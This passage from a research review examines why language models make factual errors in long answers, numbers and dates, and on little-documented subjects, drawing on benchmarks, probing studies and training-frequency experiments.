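In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to a cumulative load, meaning that the more facts a model has to deal with, the worse it retrieves each one. But they do not show that the fifth questions are as easy as the first, which this explanation requires. The long question lists the facts in the order o3-mini wrote them, and they do not mention shuffling them. A model that writes questions from an encyclopedia article may well start with the basic facts at the top and move on to details.

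Most models got 30% to 50% of the single questions right, so the 51.3% for the first fact in a long answer is almost certainly higher than the average for single questions. The other four questions could have given the models a hint, but it is more likely that the first questions are easier than the rest. The researchers could check this with data they already have by calculating single-question accuracy separately for each position. If it also falls from about 50% to about 30%, position in the answer has little effect.

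The prompt asks for a "clear and concise" response, but the judge gives no credit for a question that the long answer does not address. A model that answers four questions and leaves out the fifth therefore gets the same score as one that invents a fifth answer.

### Runs of right and wrong answers

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that an answer was more likely to be correct if the previous one was. Accuracy was 45% straight after a correct answer and 57% after four correct ones. It was 30% straight after a wrong answer and 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as momentum within the response, in which one error helps to cause the next.

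The same pattern would appear if some topics were easier than others. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being correct on the easy half of topics and a 20% chance on the hard half, and no answer affects any other. Four correct answers in a row would strongly suggest that the topic is easy, so the fifth answer would likely be correct too.

| Preceding answers | Accuracy in SLAQ | Accuracy in the invented example |
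|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Four correct | 57% | 60% |
| One correct | 45% | 50% |
| Three wrong | 24% | 24% |

The invented example comes close to the real results without any momentum. The runs are therefore very weak evidence that one error causes another, though this doesn't prove that errors in SLAQ are independent. SLAQ also likely mixes easy and hard topics, because it deliberately took half of them from little-viewed pages. A better test would compare long answers on topics where the model had answered the same number of single questions correctly.

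### Different components for the same fact

The researchers then looked for differences in how four small Qwen models process the two formats internally. They tested attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. For each token of an answer, they set the output of one component at a time to zero, a method called ablation, and measured how much the model's score for that token changed. They then found the smallest set of components that restored at least 90% of the original score.

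The comparison covered 240 facts. The model got half of them right in both formats and the other half right in only one. When both answers were right, an average of 31.6% of the components in either set appeared in both, compared with 27.2% when one answer was wrong. A simple classifier using six such measures of similarity predicted which group a fact belonged to with 76% accuracy according to the results section and 78% according to the abstract. Guessing would give 50%. The best single measure was how similarly the attention heads ranked in importance in the two formats.

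This fits the idea that a long prompt can make a model retrieve a fact in a different way, which sometimes fails. But part of the result also has a more ordinary explanation. Two correct answers usually contain the same words, while a wrong answer contains different words, which are unlikely to depend on exactly the same components. The difference in components could therefore be a result of the error as easily as its cause.

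### Four explanations and their predictions

If longer answers really are less accurate, there are at least four possible reasons, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Error propagation: one false statement makes the next more likely | Planting an error lowers the accuracy of what follows |
| Divided attention: each extra request reduces what the model devotes to the others | A fact becomes less accurate as requests are added, even if all the other answers are right |
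| Early stopping: the model ends its answer too soon | Rows are missing, but those that appear are as accurate as before |
| Running out of known facts: the model gives what it knows best first | Accuracy falls only if the extra length requires less familiar facts |

### Error propagation

Error propagation is often called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then justified with a false claim. When the researchers asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had the knowledge to avoid the false claims but made them to support their first answer.

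This is convincing for explanations, where the second statement has to fit the first. Most facts in a list or biography depend less closely on each other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by making the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false and having the model continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth by a day and a year. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose from 90.8% to 91.2% in everything after the first sentence. In the unaltered biographies, errors were slightly more common right after another error, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared beyond the next fact.

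Planting an error tests cause and effect better than counting runs does, but these errors were mild, since little else in a biography depends on an exact date of birth. A wrong key in a table is more serious because the rest of the row describes whatever the key identifies. Snowballing is therefore more plausible within a row than from one row to the next.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which studied long free-text answers by open models and had Claude check each claim by web search. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion, it was 1.71 times as likely. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the smallest model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported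 one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the difference between the two rates also grows, from about 6 percentage points to about 21.

On one set of prompts, 63% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's claims were unsupported at the start of a response, and this rate rose by 14% in relative terms, to roughly 72% by the end. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate started at 11% and rose by 153%, to roughly 28%. The larger model was still far more accurate at the end of a response than the smaller one was at the start, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models are less reliable is misleading.

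It is also unclear how much of this is snowballing. To control for the difficulty of the topic, Chakrabarti kept only responses with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. But such responses can still differ greatly in difficulty, and neighbouring claims tend to concern the same part of a subject, such as an actor's least-known films. In an intervention on six models, a program compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of a stronger model during writing. Where the two differed sharply, the program made the most disputed words less likely, and unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%. But the stronger model may have contributed knowledge that the weaker one lacked, even though the program held the average disagreement constant. A direct test would correct the first error and let the same model continue, which is close to the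 reverse of what Zhao and colleagues did.

### Divided attention

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of divided attention. For the main test, the researchers selected tasks that a model had solved alone in all three attempts, then put 3 to 20 of them, unchanged, in one prompt. The tasks were independent, so no answer could help or harm another in an obvious way. All the models lost accuracy on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points with ten questions in a prompt, and some smaller models lost much more.

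These are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The open models wrote fewer steps per task when the prompt contained more tasks. A task in a group of ten typically got about 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. The models could still do tasks that needed little reasoning, but they tended to fail those that needed a lot.

Li and colleagues found no such loss on questions with one-word or numeric factual answers. Six of the seven open models they tested were slightly more accurate when a prompt contained six of these questions than when it contained one. The seventh model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, but largely because it stopped following the answer format, another formatting failure that looks like a loss of knowledge. Most models did get worse towards the end of a prompt with 20 mathematics problems, but the newest open model, Qwen3.8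 27B, did not, so accuracy does not always fall later in a prompt.

This is hard to reconcile with the load that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe, at least for facts a model knows well. When asked the factual questions alone, the models tested by Li and colleagues got 72% to 93% right, whereas those in SLAQ got less than half. Perhaps extra requests reduce accuracy only on facts that a model barely remembers. The decline in SLAQ could also be mainly due to harder questions in the later positions.

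The result suggests that as a table grows, accuracy should fall more for cells that a model has to work out, such as a growth rate, a ranking or whether a row meets a condition, than for cells it can recall. But a list of 20 questions is much shorter than a large table, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment with hundreds of cells.

### Early stopping and less familiar facts

The evidence for early stopping is clearest in lists and tables. *MoNaCo* (2025) tested GPT-4o on thousands of questions whose answers are lists. The model's precision was 75% to 80%, but its recall fell sharply as the number of expected answers grew. The missing counties fit the same pattern, as does GPT-4o's gain on WikiTabGen when it listed the keys before writing each row separately. Every row in an incomplete table may be right, so a user who doesn't know how many rows to expect can't easily notice that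 some are missing.

The remaining explanation is that longer answers contain harder facts. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500 words. To test whether length itself was responsible, they had the model write a fixed-length passage about a person's career after passages of varying length about something else. The accuracy of the career passage stayed between about 92% and 93%. They also found that 400 words divided between two topics were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than 400 words on one topic, such as a person's early life, presumably because the model could include only the facts it was most likely to get right about each.

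This matters less when the user has fixed the table's rows and columns, because the model can't choose easier facts. But larger tables tend to include less familiar rows. An actor's ten best-known films are easier to get right than the full list of eighty, even if length itself has no effect. A comparison between small and large tables therefore partly measures how familiar their subjects are.

*ListQA* offers further evidence on whether the format of the answer causes the errors. Every model scored lower when a question asked for details of each item, such as who received an award and whether they won, as well as the items themselves. But every model improved greatly when given the Wikipedia page with the answer, even though it still had to write the same structured list, so writing the list is not the main difficulty. The comparison can't show whether the missing facts are absent from the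 model's weights or only hard to retrieve, because the page helps in both cases. Asking for each missing item separately would help to distinguish the two.

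## Numbers and dates: error rates by type of answer and evidence from inside the model

The more numeric tables in WikiTabGen scored lower mainly because the models filled in wrong figures, but those tables may also have differed in size and subject. Testing models on one fact at a time removes the effect of table size. In such tests, models have particular trouble with dates, but results conflict for other quantities, such as areas and heights.

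### Error rates by type of answer

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, tested 31 models available in 2023 on FACT-BENCH, a set of short closed-book questions. They built the questions from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only facts that also appear in the subject's Wikipedia article. The questions cover 134 properties, of which 22 have dates as answers, 22 have numbers, and 90 have names or other text. GPT-4 did best, answering 65.9% of questions correctly after seeing ten examples. The GPT and Llama models did worse on dates and numbers than on text, and did badly on many of the date questions. They did well on questions about countries.

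A newer test found a different pattern. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, drew 2,000 facts from Wikidata, 500 of each of four types, and asked GPT-4o about them without giving it any documents. These are the results for English, leaving out the 2% to 3% of questions that it declined to answer:

| Type of fact | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (dates and periods) | 63.4% | 34.2% |
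| Relational (people and organisations) | 65.8% | 31.7% |
| Quantity (measurements) | 80.9% | 16.5% |
| Geographic (locations) | 84.8% | 12.8% |

The sample covered three groups of languages, so each type probably had only about 170 questions in English. That gives standard errors of about 3 to 4 percentage points. The small gap between temporal and relational facts could be due to chance, but the 18-point gap between dates and quantities almost certainly isn't.

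Dates were hard in both studies, but the results for quantities differ. Quantities were harder than text in FACT-BENCH but only half as error-prone as relational facts in FactNet. One likely reason is that the studies compare numbers with different kinds of text. In another part of their paper, Shen and colleagues list spouses, parents and children as typical relational facts. FACT-BENCH's text answers include the country a river is in, which is much easier to name than a little-known person's spouse. Shen and colleagues' typical quantities are elevation, area and height, which rarely change, while FACT-BENCH also includes stadium capacities and numbers of deaths, on which sources often disagree. Scoring may also matter. Shen and colleagues convert units before comparing answers, but they don't say how close a quantity has to be to count as correct. If they accepted rounded figures, scores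 would have risen for quantities but not for dates.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) offers some evidence that number questions aren't harder for models just because they cover more obscure topics. It uses Japanese quiz questions that both people and models had answered. All the models had relatively low accuracy on questions whose answers were written in numerals, and these questions were harder for the models than for people.

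### Newer benchmarks and acceptable ranges

The two main closed-book benchmarks for newer models don't report scores by type of answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives only overall scores for 13 models on its 1,000 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does the same for 15 models on the 2,104 questions of FACTS Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and GPT-5 about 56%. Both teams describe the mix of answer types and label their public questions by type, so anyone with the models' answers could calculate the breakdown. Without it, it is hard to tell whether the gap between dates and other answers has narrowed.

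Haas and colleagues treat dates as a possible special weakness. They chose their questions from the original SimpleQA, where 32.8% of the questions asked for a date, and reduced this share partly to avoid unfairly penalising models that are bad at dates.

They also replaced a general rule, which required an answer to be right to the last significant figure, with a range for each question:

| Kind of number | Accepted error | Share of numeric questions |
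|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | None | 44% |
| Medium quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About ±1% | 42% |
| Large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About ±5% | 6% |

They set aside the remaining 8% as identifiers, codes or errors in the data. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The answer is 8,282, and the new rule accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Cheng and colleagues also attach ranges to some answers, such as 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene.

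### Reading numbers from hidden states

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has no information about the number or has an approximate value but outputs the wrong digits. Researchers look for evidence in the model's hidden states. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, written w·h + b. Researchers choose w and b so that the result is as close as possible to a known quantity, such as a birth year. If the probe also works on examples they did not use for fitting, the hidden state contains information about that quantity.

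In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used probes to read numbers that appear in the prompt from models' hidden states. In Mistral-7B, a probe for a number's logarithm recovered the number with a median error of 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on text from scientific papers. The researchers then gave seven open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. When asked directly, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, was right 94% of the time when asked.

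Part of this gap exists because the researchers trained the probes for this exact task, while the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B mostly ignored the values and chose the second number, apparently copying the example. After the researchers trained the models on the task, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, compared with about 96% for the probes. So the models had represented the sizes of the numbers well, but had not learned to use them for this question. Because both numbers were in the prompt, these results are little evidence of whether a model can recall a city's population.

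AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to recall in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, and kept only the questions the models answered correctly. They then used a type of linear probe to predict the answer from the hidden state at the question mark, before the model had written any digits. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions are in exactly the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one.

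| Model | Birth year | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.03 | 0.62 |

AlQuabeh and colleagues explain the larger model's result by noting that populations change, sources report them inconsistently, and texts often round them. This explanation is plausible, but the smaller model shows the opposite pattern, so the evidence that models store birth years more neatly than populations comes from only one model.

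The same paper reports that models compress large numbers, roughly as a logarithmic scale does. On such a scale, 1,000 and 1,100 are as far apart as 1,000,000 and 1,100,000, so the same amount of noise causes a much larger absolute error in a large number. To check whether the models were responding only to the length of a number, the researchers repeated the test with strings of random letters. In some models the letter strings were much less orderly than the numbers, but in Mistral-7B their rank correlation was 0.89, against 0.96 for numbers, so the apparent encoding of size may partly be an encoding of length.

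Even an accurate probe may have found information the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. The model continues the phrase "was born in 19" after a person's name, and the researchers record the probability it gives each of the ten digits for the decade. If the probe has found what the model uses, shifting the hidden state in the probe's direction should move these probabilities towards earlier or later decades. Earlier research had already found a direction that does this, so if a probe's direction doesn't, the problem is in the probe. The paper concludes that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick features that don't steer the answer properly. Word associations can also mislead researchers, because a person's name tends to appear near words typical of their era, which could be enough to predict a rough birth year.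 *World Properties without World Models* (2026) therefore uses simple word vectors, which reflect only how words occur together in Wikipedia, as a baseline for such probes.

### Comparing two entities

Language models can give a value for each of two things but don't always use those values to compare them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, covering ten attributes that included building height, city population and stadium capacity. They also asked the models for each value separately. Comparing those values would have given the correct answer much more often than the models did when asked to compare directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at the direct comparison.

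The researchers suspected that a model might use three shortcuts, preferring whichever name comes first or second in the question, the more popular entity, or the one whose name tends to occur near words like "longest". In real data these cues are often right, since people write a lot about Mount Everest because it is so high. They therefore selected questions so that each cue was right exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers.

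The order of the names had the largest effect overall. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. Models were about 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the larger entity was also the more popular one, and 5% to 15% more likely when word associations favored the correct answer. Having the correct numbers helped larger models more, and made the largest ones about 50% more likely to be right. The larger models relied on their numbers mainly when the two values were far enough apart for a rough estimate to be sufficient.

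Reasoning before answering improved the Qwen3 models' accuracy by five to nine percentage points. They were still not fully consistent, partly because they sometimes chose an answer first and then produced numbers to support it. Current models reason more and probably do better, but Lehmann and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

Many requests for tables involve a comparison, such as listing only mountains above 4,000 metres or sorting companies by size. A model could give a mountain's correct elevation when asked and still wrongly include or exclude it from the list. It is probably safer to ask for the elevations and filter them with ordinary code, although RelationalFactQA's chain-of-thought method, which works this way, had mixed results.

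### Digits and tokens

One explanation for wrong numbers is that models write them in pieces. Some models use a separate token for each digit, while others group up to three digits in a token. Each extra token is another chance to make a mistake, as is each extra cell in a row.

Names also take several tokens, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. The parts of a name help to predict each other, and very few continuations make sense after "Kyrgyz". After the first 4 in 414.87, however, any digit could follow, and the model has to recall the right one. Splitting also hides how close two numbers are. The years 1939 and 1940 differ in both of their last two digits, so a model that gives them similar probabilities has to select the decade before it writes the final digit.

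The direct evidence on tokenization mostly concerns arithmetic and how models represent numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite research showing that models represent numbers digit by digit, and that base 10 works better for numerical reasoning than a larger base. This evidence doesn't show that a different tokenizer would help a model remember a city's area. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same text with different tokenizers and compare how many numbers each version could recall.

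### Approximate sizes and conflicting values

A model may also know roughly how large something is without knowing the exact number. The probing results fit this idea, as does GPT-4.1's good score on numbers under RelationalFactQA's loose tolerance. An estimate that is off by 19% can distinguish a town from a large city, but it is far too inaccurate for a table of populations. But a probe's error may come from the probe rather than the model.

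Many errors don't look like near misses, however. Of GPT-4o's wrong answers in FactNet, 28% were date substitutions, such as giving the date of someone's death as their date of birth. In that example the model recalls a correct date but puts it in the wrong place, so representing the size of numbers more accurately might not prevent the mistake. Checking that the person was born before they died would sometimes catch it. Another 24% of the wrong answers had the correct unit but an incorrect value, and Shen and colleagues do not report how far off those values were.

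Conflicting values are a third possible cause. A city's population depends on the year and on whether the figure includes the suburbs, so the training text may contain a dozen different answers, each right for some purpose. *SimpleQA Verified* gives a rough idea of how common this is. Haas and colleagues removed 44 numeric questions because at least one source differed from the original answer by more than 5%. About 200 numeric questions remained, so nearly one in five failed the check, though some of these probably failed because the original answer was wrong.

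Some tests now separate this problem from ordinary errors. *norregel* (2026) is a benchmark of numbers in Norwegian law, such as age limits. It classes an answer as outdated if it matches an earlier version of the law, and as wrong if it matches neither the requested version nor an earlier one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tells models to state every value they recall if reputable sources disagree. Facts that change over time are still hard for recent models. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) covers facts with an earlier and a later value. Without documents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 exactly matched a given reference value at most 25% of the time. Many of these facts are not numbers, and exact matching also penalises differences in wording.

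Conflicting values can't explain the errors in dates of birth, which don't change and on which most sources agree. They are a better explanation for errors in populations, revenues and visitor numbers. Users can address these errors by putting the year and the definition in the question or column heading.

### Strict scoring

Some numeric errors come from how researchers mark answers. In FACT-BENCH, Yuan and colleagues accept every alternative name that Wikidata lists for a person or place, but numbers have no such alternatives and dates vary only in format. If the question asks for a full date, the model has to get the day, month and year right, and an answer one day off scores the same as one a century off.

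In *SimpleQA Verified*, adding acceptable ranges for numeric answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on 1,073 questions, or about 20 more correct answers. Only about 200 of the questions were numeric, so the ranges raised the score on those by about ten percentage points, a large effect for a scoring rule. If the model's original error rate was about the same on numeric questions as on others, the ranges turned roughly a quarter of its numeric errors into correct answers. The remaining errors either fell outside the ranges or were on questions that require an exact answer.

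### How much information an answer contains

Numbers also tend to have more possible values than other kinds of answer. Identifying the right one of N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. That is 4.3 bits for 20 categories and 13.3 bits for 10,000 possible numbers.

A model needs fewer bits to answer correctly if answers within a tolerance are accepted. Suppose the true value lies between 1,000 and 10,000 and is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. With a tolerance of ±10%, the highest accepted answer is 1.22 times the lowest. About 11.5 such ranges fit between 1,000 and 10,000, so the model needs about 3.5 bits.

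| What the model has to get right | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Number from 1,000 to 10,000, within ±10% | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| One of 20 categories | 20 | 4.3 |
| Year within a known century | 100 | 6.6 |
| Number from 1,000 to 10,000, within ±1% | 115 | 6.8 |
| One of about 200 countries | 200 | 7.6 |
| Number from 1,000 to 10,000, within ±0.1% | 1,150 | 10.2 |
| One of 10,000 numbers, exactly | 10,000 | 13.3 |
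| Exact day within a known century | 36,525 | 15.2 |

By this measure, a number is easier to get right than a choice between 20 categories under RelationalFactQA's ±10% tolerance, but much harder than the name of a country under WikiTabGen's ±0.1%.

Guessing therefore works much better for categories than for numbers. Suppose a model can answer half the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest. With 20 equally likely categories it scores 52.5%, and with 10,000 equally likely numbers it scores 50.005%. Real categories are rarely equally likely. If one category is the right answer to 40% of the questions the model guesses on, always guessing that category gives a score of 70%. So a model can score about 20 points higher on categories than on numbers even if it can answer the same share of both without guessing.

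The calculation fits several results. Countries are easy in FACT-BENCH, full dates are hard in both studies, and spouses are hard in FactNet even though the answers are text, because there are millions of possible names. FactNet's low error rate for quantities fits less well, since an exact area should take at least as much information as a date. Perhaps the scoring accepted rounded values, or the sample contained many well-known ones. The calculation also assumes that all possible answers are equally likely, which is unrealistic. Most people have fewer than five children, so the number of children takes only one or two bits even though it is a numeric answer.

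### Why wrong numbers are hard to notice

A schema that requires a number will accept a wrong one, and checking the unit or the number of decimal places rarely helps. Changing one digit of a number almost always produces another valid number, unlike changing one letter of a name, which often produces something that isn't a name. A schema can limit a category field to a fixed list, which at least excludes invented categories, but no such list exists for a city's area.

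Wrong numbers also tend to be plausible. If a model roughly knows the size of a number, its wrong answer will be about as large as the right one. In the earlier planet example, 6,972 km is a reasonable diameter for Mars, and only someone who knows or looks up the correct figure, 6,792 km, would notice the error. Giving all four digits also suggests a precision the model may not have. Models seldom leave the cell blank, either. On FactNet's English date questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 2.4% of the time and was wrong 34.2% of the time.

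Comparing cells catches more errors than checking each cell alone, because a wrong value often conflicts with something else in the row. A program can test whether a person died after they were born, whether a budget's parts add up to its total, or whether a population divided by an area matches the stated density. An error can still get through if the model derived one cell from the other, since both will then be wrong but consistent.

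## Little-documented subjects: studies of training frequency and the theory behind them

A model can recall a date or a population figure only if it learned it from its training text, and one mention is rarely enough. Two groups independently published evidence for this in late 2022. One found that accuracy correlated with page views. The other counted the relevant documents in the training text, then deleted some and trained a model again. A mathematical theory also links a model's rate of false statements to the share of facts that occur only once in its training text, but it explains less of the experimental evidence than it first seems to.

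### Page views and document counts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 closed-book questions built from Wikidata triples with 16 kinds of relation. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models were better mainly on popular subjects. The best of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it scored 19%, hardly more than the 15% and 16% scored by GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

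Popularity made the most difference for questions about who directed a film and none for questions about which country something is in. Accuracy on the country questions was high even for obscure subjects, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. Models also tend to give the most common answer, such as red when asked for a colour. A country column in a table of obscure people can therefore be mostly right even if the model has learned very little about them.

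At about the same time, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues independently studied training frequency in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They counted the documents relevant to each question in the training text of the GPT-Neo and BLOOM models, which the developers had published. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

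Many of the "relevant" documents do not state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of them, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A fact with ten relevant documents may therefore be stated in only three or four of them. The number of documents that mention only the subject is a weaker predictor of accuracy. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject did not predict accuracy.

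Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at human annotators, who were most accurate on the rarest questions. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so their accuracy shows only that the rare questions were clear, and is little evidence of how hard the facts are to remember.

### Retraining without the relevant documents

Their retraining test is much stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model from scratch on the rest.

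The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, the two models did about equally badly. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The second model also had 30% less training, but Kandpal and colleagues describe the general effect as slight.

However, the test compares many documents with none, and a model unsurprisingly fails to learn a fact when its training data contains no text about it. The test doesn't show how much accuracy improves between 10 documents and 100. Deleting a random half or nine tenths of the documents for each question would have measured that directly.

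### A training text with every mention labelled

Searching for a subject's name can give an inaccurate count of its mentions. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city and the animal. For *LMEnt* (2025), Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues used software to label about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia. They trained 12 models on this text alone, so they could look up which entities appeared in a model's training text at each step.

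The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the models' accuracy on PopQA better than page views or the number of passages that mention either one alone. Increasing the model's size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but made little difference for rarer ones.

Frequency only partly explains which facts a model gets right. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned about 8% of the facts it had just seen one to ten times, and forgot about 5% of those it had seen more than 1,000 times. For very frequent facts, it was also right more often when the text named both entities instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". These models are tiny by current standards and answered only about 7% of PopQA questions correctly overall, so they can't show what much larger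 models do with rare facts.

### 1,400 facts and 201 models

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 1,400 facts in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical questions ask when a museum opened or what a computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions by which of six models of increasing size could answer them. Tier 3, for example, contains questions that a model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. Tier 7 contains questions that none of the six could answer.

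Among 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. The gain differed greatly between tiers.

| Tier | Gain per tenfold increase in size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Most models can recall the facts in tier 1, and few open models are large enough to recall many in tiers 6 and 7. In the tiers between, size makes a very large difference. On tier 3, scores range from near zero for models with under a billion parameters to 97% for the largest open ones. Larger models can recall facts from higher tiers, but their accuracy still falls as the tiers rise. The best models tested get only 22% to 28% of tier 7 right, and some of those answers are probably guesses.

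Li defined the tiers by what models of different sizes could answer, so larger models were almost certain to do better on the higher ones. The tiers usefully measure how far a model's recall extends, but they are not independent evidence that obscurity causes errors. Citation counts are somewhat better evidence, since Li did not use them to assign tiers. The median computer scientist in tier 3 has 6,859 citations, compared with 325 in tier 7.

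These results help reconcile the earlier studies. Mallen and colleagues found that scale barely helps with rare facts, while Kandpal and colleagues found slow but steady gains. If models start to learn facts of a given obscurity only above a certain size, a study will find a large effect of scale when its models are near that size for the rare facts it tests, and almost none when they are far below it. This also casts doubt on Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. They extended a straight line, but accuracy on facts of similar obscurity seems to rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off.

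Newer models are not better at recalling obscure facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall scores for models of a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, scores for a given size rose by about two points a month. So a small new model that reasons as well as a large old one will probably know fewer obscure facts.

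In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) re-examined the first version of the study and found that the scoring code did not match its description and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the study's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so its size estimates for closed models are unreliable. The lack of improvement over time held in every check they tried. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions.

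A low score can also reflect caution. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.6%, but on tier 5 Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Claude Sonnet 4 may well have been able to answer many of those questions correctly.

### Well-known subjects with little-known facts

Each of the usual measures of popularity can diverge from the number of times a model has read a particular fact.

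| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Page views | People may visit a page for reasons unrelated to the fact |
| Facts recorded in a database | An automated import can add a dozen facts about a village that hardly any text mentions |
| Mentions of the subject in training text | Most mentions may leave out the fact |
| Mentions of the subject together with the answer | The text may mention both without connecting them |

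Page views, which WikiTabGen also uses, predict accuracy better than their reputation suggests. For 78 of Li's questions, they had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. The number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject had a correlation of about 0.50 on a larger set, and it added no predictive value once page views were known.

Popularity helps more with some facts than with others. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded or opened.

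| Language editions covering the entity | Average share of models that knew the name | Average share that knew the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

The last group has only 39 questions, so the drop in its final column may be due to chance. The growing gap still makes sense, because thousands of texts name a famous bridge but few give its opening date. This difference may also help explain why models in WikiTabGen produced correct keys more often than correct values.

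The type of subject also matters. Compared with other entities covered by as many language editions, models were about 20 percentage points better on the founding years of journals and 31 points worse on towns. Li suggests this is because bibliographies constantly repeat journal names and dates, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its own page. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not count those mentions.

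### Facts stated only once

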